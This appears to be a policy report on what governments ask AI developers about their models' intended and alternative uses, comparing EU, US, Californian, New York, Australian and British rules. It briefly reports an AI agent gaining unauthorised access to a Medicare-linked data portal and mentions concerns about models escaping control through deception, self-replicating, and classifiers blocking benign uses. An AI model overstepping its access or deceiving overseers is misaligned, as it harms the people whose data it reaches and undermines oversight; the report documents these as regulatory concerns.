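# What governments ask AI developers about the intended and alternative uses of their models

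## Why governments ask what an AI model will be used for

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, such as translating a contract, answering a medical question or writing software, and other companies can build it into their products. Its developer is the organisation that trains it and first makes it available or first uses it. Governments increasingly ask developers what their models are for, what else people could use them for, and what safety tests have shown the models can do. Manufacturers of most products can answer such questions briefly, because they sell a product, such as a lift or a heart drug, for a known purpose, and the authority that approves it starts from that purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so its developer cannot answer as briefly.

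The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in the European Commission's questions and answers on the law, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can go into a variety of downstream systems, regardless of how the developer sells it. The Act makes one exception, for models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to *General-purpose AI models* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The definition doesn't mention a purpose. It covers a model because of the range of tasks the model can perform, and that range also makes it hard to describe all the model's uses.

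### From developer to user

Most people never deal with a model directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, distinguishes a model from the system around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A developer can keep a system for its own staff, which is called internal use, or offer outsiders a finished app or an API, a connection through which another company's software sends requests to the model and receives its answers. A company that uses the API to sell a customer-service chatbot under its own name is a downstream developer, which means it adapts someone else's model or builds it into its own product.

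Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, estimate that thousands of these companies modify a model, for instance by training it further on a small dataset ("fine-tuning"). The estimate excludes firms that use a model unchanged. One Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models grew from just over 1,000 client organisations to more than 18,000 within 2023. Williams and colleagues think it unlikely that the original developer can predict the risks of every modification.

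Organisations further down the supply chain also have a limited view of how a model is used. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. The software pulls the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights from a company database, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model that anyone can download writes the reply. The passing complaint ends up as a formal report on file. The organisation that trained the language model may know only that it published a text generator, and the outside service may know only that it returned a "yes". Neumann and Singh write that each party can generally see and control only what it manages itself, and that typically nobody observes the whole.

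Governments still have a good reason to begin with the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists what developers know and outsiders mostly don't: the training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and internal test results. But developers don't know how their models are used beyond some point in the supply chain.

### Five kinds of use

The question "What is the model used for?" can mean at least five things, and the answers can be very different. One example is Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic. The user gives instructions in ordinary language, and an AI model reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer.

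Intended use is what the developer says the model is for. Anthropic wrote in *Cowork* (2026), its announcement of a follow-on product, that it had "expected developers to use [the earlier product] for coding".

An alternative use is any use other than the intended one, whether harmless or harmful. The same announcement says that developers used the tool to write code and "then quickly began using it for almost everything else". VentureBeat quotes Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, listing holiday research, slide decks, cancelling subscriptions, recovering wedding photos from a hard drive and controlling an oven. Fortune (2026) mentions people with no programming background who booked theatre tickets, filed their taxes and monitored tomato plants. Anthropic says in *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) that the number of non-technical users surprised it. Some alternative uses are easier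 to predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that systems that write working code also help people create malware. A harmful use that a developer could reasonably expect is a foreseeable misuse.

A prohibited use is one that the developer's terms forbid, though the model may be capable of it. Developers therefore add safeguards such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. These safeguards don't match the terms exactly. Anthropic said that the classifiers for its Fable 5.1 model would continue to block "some benign or borderline uses" to keep a wider safety margin. A safeguard may therefore block a task that the terms permit and the model could do.

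Safety tests sometimes reveal a possible use that the developer had not planned and that customers had not adopted. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on such tasks, and the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at turning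 software flaws into working attacks as a primary reason why Anthropic limited access to it. A government that had asked only about intended use would have been told "general-purpose", or perhaps "coding", and would not have learned about this skill.

Usage data shows what people actually do with a model. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic had a model classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Writing, fixing and testing code made up 56% of them, operating software (deploying, configuring and monitoring it) 17%, planning or exploring 14%, and data analysis or prose 13%. The share that counts as intended use depends on how "coding" is defined. It is 56% if coding means only writing, fixing and testing code, and 87% if it also includes operating software and planning or exploring. Over those seven months, the share of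 sessions spent on data analysis or prose roughly doubled, from about 10% to 20%.

### Uses and capabilities

A capability is something a model can do under given conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A use also requires a person with a purpose. Anthropic built Cowork, its product for people who don't program, on the same foundations as Claude Code, so the two have much the same capabilities. Yet software development made up only 8.7% of the 1.2 million Cowork sessions that Anthropic sampled in May 2026, a far smaller share than in Claude Code. The studies of the two products categorize sessions differently, so their figures aren't exactly comparable, but that can't explain so wide a gap. Products with much the same capabilities can have very different uses when their packaging and customers differ.

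The same capability can also have both helpful and harmful uses. A model that finds flaws in a program can help the owner repair it or a thief break into it. Regulators can test how well the model finds flaws, but they can't learn from that test which way people will use it.

The words "under given conditions" also matter, because a capability can depend on what somebody adds to the model after release. Williams and colleagues cite work by Tom Davidson and others on cheap improvements, such as giving a model a web browser or fine-tuning it. Most of the techniques studied raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A downstream developer can therefore bring out a capability that the original developer never saw and put it to use.

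### What a regulator wants the answer for

Laws and agencies are mostly organized by use. A model that helps a hospital with diagnosis concerns the health authorities, but the same model concerns whoever enforces discrimination law when an employer uses it to sift job applications. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (2023), Mulani and Whittlestone named the British bodies that could act on what developers report, including the British Standards Institution, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the regulators of digital markets and the National Security Council. No single office could do the work of all of these, so the government needs to know roughly what a model will be used for before it can send a developer's report to the right one.

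Governments also want time to prepare for harm. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, observes that until recently governments first learned of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. With earlier notice, they could prepare their cyber defences, police, schools, universities and retraining services.

Knowing a model's intended use also helps testers choose which tests to run. They have to choose because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the diversity of potential uses makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every failure. The report describes an experiment with language models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or supporting conspiracy theories, while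 their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. A tester who knew that a model was going into a companion app would have reason to look for these errors, which the scores alone would not reveal.

The last reason is to find beneficial uses. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted the government to anticipate opportunities, such as efficiencies in healthcare and education, as well as risks. Later work tends to omit this reason. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets three goals for reporting, none of which is to find beneficial uses: awareness of risks and social impacts, safer practice among developers, and enough visibility for policymakers to respond to new risks.

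### Proposals that developers report uses

Some developers already described intended uses in model cards, short documents that accompany a model's release. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted companies to give the government this information earlier. The week they wrote, three leading companies promised Britain early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone doubted that access alone would give officials enough foresight. They proposed a voluntary pilot in which companies would send "training run reports" to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, then a unit of the British government. Companies would report before, during and after training, ideally giving a month's notice before training began and another month's notice before release. A policy manager and two experts could run the pilot.

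These reports list intended use cases under capability evaluations, next to test results for the tasks that the developer expects the model to perform. This is sensible, since a developer that says its model is for coding would also show how well it codes. The reports cover harmful uses through the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as cyber-offence or weapon design, but leave out harmless alternative uses. A report of this kind on Claude Code would have listed coding but not the slide decks and the tax returns. Mulani and Whittlestone worried instead that reporting might discourage companies from running tests that could reveal risks.

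Kolt and colleagues propose a scheme with an entry for "current and anticipated applications", which covers the domains where a model is in use or soon will be, the tasks it performs there, and "usage trends and statistics". The statistics are important because they let an official compare what the developer expected with what happened. In an appendix on cybersecurity, Kolt and colleagues ask whether the developer intends the model for offensive cyber operations or defensive work, and whether it intends the model for developing software, hardware or cryptography. In the appendix on biology, they ask whether the intended users are laypeople or a particular research community.

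Kolt and colleagues propose that only government would see these answers, which they class as commercially sensitive information on development and deployment. Evidence of dangerous capabilities would also go to other participating developers and to independent experts. These outside groups would be told, for example, that a coding assistant "can find and exploit flaws in software", but only officials would be told that it is "intended for software development". This protects trade secrets, but it also means that the outside experts best placed to notice that a developer's account of its uses is too narrow would never read that account, a drawback the proposal does not discuss. Officials would have to notice the problem themselves, and Kolt and colleagues list both incomplete reporting and weak government capacity among the obstacles to their scheme.

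Belfield leaves uses out. His paper takes up a promise that sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, to assess risks before and during training and to share what they could with the public or with governments. The list of what to share before training has eight items:

- the expected start and end dates
- the expected amount of computation
- a description of the training data
- the expected capability level, and whether it approaches any risk threshold
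- how the company will monitor the model during training
- the location, ownership, energy source and size of the computing clusters
- security measures
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

Belfield does not explain why the list omits uses, but the reasoning behind the list suggests an explanation. Companies already have all the information it asks for, and officials can check several items against one another. Training time, computation and dataset size should be in some proportion to the expected capability, and if they aren't, an official has grounds for further questions. A statement about future uses cannot be checked this way before the model exists.

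The omission weakens part of Belfield's case. An expected capability level, such as the "AI Safety Levels" he gives as an example, ranks a model by how dangerous it might be, and a cyber-defence agency or testing institute can plan around that. But a school or retraining service needs to know which lessons or jobs people will use the model in, and no item on the list would provide that information.

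## How governments have put the question so far

Few governments have adopted anything like the entry for "current and anticipated applications" that Kolt and colleagues proposed. The European Union, California and New York require developers to write down what a model is for. In 2024, the United States government planned to send large developers questions every quarter, mostly about training, security and test results. That plan lapsed, and since June 2026 the government has invited developers to lend it their models for testing. Australia has announced a law but not yet passed it, and Britain relies on voluntary cooperation. The discussion in both countries is more about safety tests and incidents than about uses.

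Several of these instruments apply only to "frontier" developers, those that train the largest or most capable models. American lawmakers usually define these developers by the amount of computation used in training. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, each a single addition or multiplication.

| Instrument | Who must answer | Trigger | Questions about uses | Deadline | Who sees the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
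| US Commerce Department's proposed rule, September 2024 (not in force) | US companies, organisations and individuals | A training run above 10²⁶ operations, or a very large computing cluster | None listed, but possible under open-ended wording | Notice every quarter, answers within 30 days | The department, in confidence |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market | Intended tasks, in the model's documentation | Set in each request | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities through it; downstream developers see part |
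| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers | Training above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Intended uses and general restrictions on use | By the release of each new model | The public; a state office receives some summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended (in force from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | By release; incidents within 72 hours | The public and a new state office |
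| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Nobody; developers may volunteer | The model's result on a classified cyber benchmark | No questionnaire; officials get access to the model | Up to 30 days of access before wider release | Federal agencies |
| Australia's plan of November 2026 | Frontier companies operating in Australia | Not yet defined in law | None announced | "Rapid" notice of incidents | The government and a new regulator |
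| Britain's present practice | Nobody | Agreement between a company and the AI Security Institute | Whatever the two sides agree | None in law | The institute |

### The American questionnaire of 2024

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as large, broadly trained models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from accessing the dangerous abilities. Because the definition depends on capability, a developer can't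 exempt a model by declaring a harmless purpose.

On 26 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed to make the survey a permanent routine (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information about the industries that supply national defence.

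That legal basis influenced what the bureau asked. It argued that makers of military aircraft, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software would need to build these models into their products, so officials had to learn how many companies were developing such models, how reliable the models were, and how well the companies protected them against theft and sabotage. The bureau was asking about use, but the developer's intentions hardly mattered. It wanted to know whether the defence industry could rely on a model that its developer might have built for office work, and whether an adversary could turn the same model into a weapon.

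#### How the timetable would have worked

A company would have had to email the bureau if it was conducting a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned to start one within six months. The order set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which the bureau meant to cover in a separate survey. A company would also have had to email the bureau if it acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and a sufficiently fast network. A cluster running at that speed would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

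Notices were due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Suppose that a company decides in March to begin a large training run in the summer. The dates on which the bureau acts are invented here, because the proposal set no deadlines for the bureau itself:

- 15 April: the company sends its notice, which covers everything it plans until 15 October.
- 1 May: the bureau sends its questions.
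- 31 May: the company's answers are due, 30 days after it received the questions.
- 10 June: the bureau tells the company that the answers are incomplete.
- 24 June: the company's corrected answers are due, 14 days later.
- 1 July: the bureau asks the company to clarify one of them.
- 8 July: the clarification is due, 7 days later, unless the bureau grants an extension.
- 15 July: the next quarterly notice is due.

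The company's own deadlines add up to 51 days, so a single round of questions could take up most of a quarter even if the bureau worked fairly quickly. A company that stopped training large models would have had to confirm for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing to report.

Suppose that on 16 July, the day after its second notice, the company's testers discover that the model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The company does not have to send another notice until 15 October, 91 days later. Officials might hear sooner, because the company reports test results in its answers to the bureau's questions, not in the notice, which lists only training runs and clusters. If the company had not yet answered the questions about its July notice, it would have to include the new finding. If it had already answered them, it could leave the finding out until it answered the questions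 that followed the October notice, which it would have another 30 days to do, and it might release the model in the meantime.

During the public consultation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warned in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that quarterly reports might miss rapid breakthroughs, and recommended that the bureau request extra reports outside the schedule. This is a good objection, and it applies much more to test results than to training runs. A company plans a large training run months ahead, so a quarterly notice will usually cover it, but testers can discover a new capability in an afternoon. For example, a training plan for Claude Mythos Preview would not have mentioned its skill at computer security.

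The bureau had reasons to set fixed dates, since a regular schedule lets companies plan the work and keeps the burden down. It also invited comments on whether another frequency would work better. The Defense Production Act also let the government demand information by subpoena, but officials would first have to suspect that there was something to ask about. IAPS proposed a voluntary channel through which company staff and outsiders could report. This would have helped, because an employee or an independent tester could have alerted the bureau before the company's report was due.

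#### What the bureau would have asked

The proposal listed four topics that the questions had to address:

- training and development, under way or planned, and the security measures that protect it
- who owns and holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how the company protects them
- the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing that looks for flaws, dangerous capabilities and ways to misuse a model, together with any steps the company took in response
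- other information about safety and reliability, or about risks to national security

Intended use is not on the list. Officials could still have asked about it under the last topic, or under the statement that the questions "may not be limited to" the four. An official who wanted to judge a model's reliability could sensibly ask what the developer had built it to do. But the proposal did not require officials to ask, and a company would have learned whether they were asking only when it received the questions.

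Open-ended wording of this kind would have let the bureau add a question about a new danger without rewriting the rule, which can take a year or more. But it also means the company can't collect the information in advance. Thirty days may be enough to copy out existing test results, but it is a short time to find out what thousands of downstream developers are doing with a model.

The proposal was better at revealing harmful uses found in testing. In its explanation, the bureau said it needed red-team results on four dangers: making biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop or obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A developer that had tested for these would have had to report its findings, but the listed topics did not cover harmless alternative uses.

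The bureau also would not have heard from most companies that adapt models. The proposal counted fine-tuning as training, but the threshold applied to each training run, and fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations. At the time, the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the threshold for models was higher than the computation used to train "all or virtually all models in use". It planned to revise the thresholds as the technology changed.

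The consultation closed on 11 October 2024, and the bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction that the proposal was meant to carry out, but it did not change the Defense Production Act. A later president could rely on that law again to bring back the questionnaire, provided Congress keeps the relevant powers in force.

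### The European request

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation, including the tasks it intends the model to perform, and to keep it up to date. This duty begins when the developer places the model on the EU market, and officials can ask for the documentation later. The European Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ training operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. That is a thousandth of the American threshold, so the duty applies to many more developers. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt if they meet certain conditions, unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk.

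The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) sets out how developers can meet the duty. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. Signatories promise to have the information ready when they place a model on the market, and may use a standard form. They also promise to keep each earlier version for ten years after that date, which would let an official see how a developer's description of its model had changed. They publish contact details so that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, can request the documents.

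Under Article 91 of the Act, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. It must also mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can ask for a single item or the whole file, and for additional information that it needs to do its job. That last power is almost as open-ended as the American wording, but the AI Office has to explain why it wants the information, which gives a developer grounds to object to a question that has little to do with the stated purpose.

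National authorities can also use the procedure, starting from a particular use of a model. Suppose a company uses another developer's model to build and sell software that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk. If the national authority examines the software but can't judge whether it complies without knowing more about the model, Article 75(3) lets it turn to the AI Office, which can then request the information from the model's developer. No other instrument in the table has a procedure like this. Because the request concerns one existing product, the developer doesn't have to predict every use. But the request comes late, when the authority is already examining the product.

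Downstream developers also receive part of the documentation. They can ask for more if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to meet their own legal duties, and signatories promise to reply within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional. The chapter's commitments bind the model's developer but not its customers, so a downstream developer that builds something unexpected has no duty under the code to tell the company that trained the model.

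The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer. If the Commission can't tell from the documents whether a developer complies, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it. The Act doesn't oblige the Commission to announce its requests, and Article 78 requires officials to protect the confidential information they obtain. The lack of public requests is therefore weak evidence that the AI Office has sent none.

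Under the European procedure, a developer that learns of an important new use should update its file if the change is relevant, but the AI Office may not see the update until it next asks. The Act partly makes up for this delay for the largest models. Developers whose models pass 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, and developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents.

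### Published answers in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish a report by the time they release a new model. The report must include the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Unlike the Commerce Department's proposal, it counts computation for later fine-tuning and other major modifications toward that threshold.

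Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, add summaries of their risk assessments to each report, and send summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a model could contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A developer's risk summary can therefore leave out most ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice or unfair hiring. The entry on intended uses has no such limit, so a reader might at least learn from it that a developer is aiming a model at doctors or recruiters.

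Anyone can read these reports, whereas Kolt and colleagues proposed disclosing intended uses only to government. A hospital, a journalist or a rival's safety team can compare the published description with what the model does in practice. But a developer writing for the public has good reason to be brief and general. "Coding, analysis and general assistance" would be a truthful entry for most large models, and an official could do little with it. SB 53 has no procedure for follow-up questions like the seven-day clarifications in the federal proposal. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a vague answer isn't obviously a violation.

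Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act applies to large frontier developers from January 2027, and differs from California's law mainly in the deadline for reports and the agency that receives them. Developers must report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, while California generally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's reports go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which already examines companies. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

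Neither state's incident rules would necessarily lead a developer to report an unexpected use. If a developer finds that half its customers use a coding tool for something else, but nothing has gone wrong, it has no incident to report.

### Access in place of answers

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 takes a different approach. According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues wrote for clients of the law firm Skadden, the order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests that measures how good a model is at advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days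 before a wider release.

After that, the order envisages a release to "trusted partners" whom the developer and the government choose together. Agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, may also get the model. Presumably this is meant to let defenders find and fix flaws in their software before attackers get the same tool. The order gives officials some influence over the model's uses, because they help decide who uses it first, but it contains no questionnaire about those uses.

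When officials test a model directly rather than asking the developer about it, they don't have to rely on the developer's honesty or on its having thought of the right test. They may also know of threats that they can't describe to a company. But the benchmark measures only cyber skills, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens and mediocre at hacking would not qualify, whatever its developer knew about it. Officials also can't learn from 30 days with a model who will buy it or for what purpose.

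The arrangement is also voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval before release. Levi and colleagues note that it doesn't provide for penalties against companies that stay out, but they think those companies could be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or trusted partner status. They advise developers to assess their models' cyber skills themselves and to make sure that some of their staff have security clearances. Some commentators fear the arrangement is a first step towards stricter regulation, while others think a voluntary scheme is too weak for the danger.

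### Plans in Australia and Britain

Australia's plans began with an incident in June 2026, when, according to OpenAI, one of its models gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the country's universal healthcare system. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* identifies the portal as the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and the intruder as an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself. The government commissioned a rapid review in September. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation and a regulator to enforce it (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026).

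All frontier companies operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. According to White, they would also have to assess risks and make ongoing disclosures about their safety and security frameworks. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Two of these were to consider compulsory reports of "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

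None of the announced duties requires developers to describe their models' intended or alternative uses. The incident helps to explain this, because no developer would have listed entry into a health-statistics portal among its model's uses. A report on what went wrong was more useful to the Australian government than a better description of the product would have been. The risk assessments could still lead developers to consider uses, since it is hard to assess a model's risks without some idea of how people will use it, though much will depend on the text of the law. The government had already planned a set of mandatory standards for AI, including a framework for large data centres, and the law firm Clayton Utz expected in its briefing *From Principles to Power Points* that this legislation would reach Parliament early in 2027.

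Britain has an institute with a strong reputation for testing models but no law that obliges developers to cooperate with it. The government was still noncommittal in September 2026, when the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons business committee that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). The committee was already preparing to question the companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) gave examples of what members might ask, such as whether safety tests before release should be compulsory and whether companies would accept a duty to report deceptive behaviour by a model. None of the examples concerned what the models are for.

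All four companies sent representatives on 13 October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first and said they had left over safety concerns. A hearing like this is another way to question developers, and it needs no threshold or form. The answers are public, but witnesses choose how much detail to give.

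The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the British arrangements. Several concern information: the government has no statutory power to access models, nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, developers don't have to show evidence of safety before release, and they don't have to report incidents. The committee observes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, or action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

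The committee starts from the fact that frontier AI "can serve many purposes, rather than solely perform a specific task", but its list of ten gaps does not include the lack of a duty to declare those purposes. This omission makes sense if the main worry is catastrophe, because a declaration of purpose is poor evidence that a model is safe. It is less helpful to the equality and health regulators discussed earlier, though they might benefit from the committee's broader suggestions, which include a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and a set of digital rights.

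On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for a conversation he wants to continue during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham called for human control of AI, transparency, independent verification and a focus on beneficial uses. He said transparency meant developers "having to be transparent about what they know" and reporting incidents rapidly. Taken literally, "what they know" covers much more than any British proposal so far, because developers know a good deal about how customers use their products. But Burnham offered the phrase as the start of a discussion, not as the wording of a law.

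### Burden and trade secrets

The Trump administration justified its break with Biden's AI policy partly by saying that the earlier order placed unnecessary burdens on companies. The Commerce Department estimated that the quarterly questionnaire would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. If only five companies had to answer, it would be 1,000 hours each. Either figure is small for a company that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and the Federal Register notice describes all the companies likely to be affected as "well-resourced".

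The estimate is less reassuring than it looks, because the bureau had not yet written the questionnaire and could include questions outside the listed topics. Copying existing test results takes little work, but answering a question about how customers use a model could take much more, because the developer might have to gather information from thousands of other companies. Whether the burden is reasonable therefore depends more on the questions than on the number of reports.

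The worry about smaller companies is greater in Europe, because the threshold is much lower there. The European Union code partly addresses this by requiring a company that takes on a developer's duties by modifying someone else's model to document only its own modification. Some other small developers are exempt because their models are open source. Large developers complain instead that they must describe the same model to several governments in several formats. New York's decision to follow California's wording reduces that duplication, at least within the United States.

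Trade secrets are a harder problem. A broad statement of intended use can't be very secret, since companies announce it when they release a product. They would want to protect details such as unreleased products, customers' names and usage by industry. The 2024 questionnaire would also have covered the security of model weights and the location of computing clusters. The bureau called this information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. A collection of every leading company's security arrangements in one office would be attractive to spies.

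Governments usually protect what developers submit by restricting what officials may disclose. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish or disclose companies' submissions unless the president determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence. The EU's AI Act has confidentiality rules for both officials and downstream developers. The June 2026 order promises protection for intellectual property and against leaks by insiders. California lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years.

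Under strict confidentiality, an answer may not reach the office that can use it. IAPS wanted the Commerce Department to set criteria for passing on safety-critical information, and to tag reports by subject so that they could be sent in groups to the relevant bodies. More ambitiously, it suggested that the bureau become a clearing house that sorts reports before sharing them. This would have helped get reports about medical uses to the health authorities. It would also have needed careful legal work, since companies are more willing to answer fully when their answers are kept secret, but that secrecy makes it harder to share the answers with outside evaluators.

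In Britain, which has no such rules, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Companies can have good reasons for redactions, and a compulsory request would have required Anthropic to show the passages only to the officials who asked, not to the public. But where cooperation is voluntary, a company can withhold such passages from officials too.

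## Intended use: what the developer says the model is for

The European Union and California both ask for a model's intended uses, meaning the uses the developer puts forward in its documents, terms or marketing. Officials can't observe what a maker privately intends, so under product law they infer it from what the maker says and, in the United States, also from what it does.

### How American law establishes a maker's intent

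The American rule on medical devices, *§ 801.4 Meaning of intended uses* in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations, defines intended uses as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Officials can establish that intent from the product's design, how it is distributed, and what those people say about it in labels, advertisements or speech. They can also consider the seller's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose that is neither labelled nor advertised.

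A product's intended use can determine whether it is a medical device. The law firm Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021) quotes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, on how it judges this. Officials may consider a product's design when deciding whether its maker intends it "to affect the structure or any function of the body", which would make it a device. A company that designed a wristband to correct its wearer's heartbeat would have trouble avoiding device regulation by calling the wristband jewellery.

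When the FDA first reviews a new device, it typically relies on the maker's application, especially the draft label, to determine its intended use, as FDA Law Blog explained in *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017). Once the device is on sale, the FDA can draw on much wider evidence. A distributor that sells a device for a new purpose must supply labelling for that purpose.

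This approach works because most devices have only a few purposes. Under the companion rule, *§ 801.5 Medical devices; adequate directions for use*, directions may be inadequate if they leave out any part of a statement of "all conditions, purposes, or uses". A complete statement is easy to write for a thermometer but impossible for a model that drafts contracts, fixes software and plans holidays, because its developer can't list every use.

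### The European "intended purpose"

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, defines the intended purpose of an AI system as what its provider means people to use it for, including the setting and the "conditions of use". The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Officials look for the intended purpose in what the provider has written or said in its instructions, sales and promotional material, and technical documentation. Unlike the American rule, the definition doesn't mention the product's design or what the provider knows about its customers. The updated text of the EU AI Act's *Article 3* shows that amendments in 2026 left the definition unchanged.

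The EU AI Act's concept of "intended purpose" comes from European product safety law. It may largely determine which companies bear the Act's heaviest duties, according to CEE Legal Matters in *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. The concept suits a product with a single use. For example, the provider of software that ranks job applicants might say that recruiters at large companies will use it to shortlist people for sales jobs and will review every ranking. An official can then test the software on sales applications and check whether recruiters review the rankings. Other definitions in the Act depend on the intended purpose. The Act defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve that purpose, so performance can't be measured until someone has stated the purpose.

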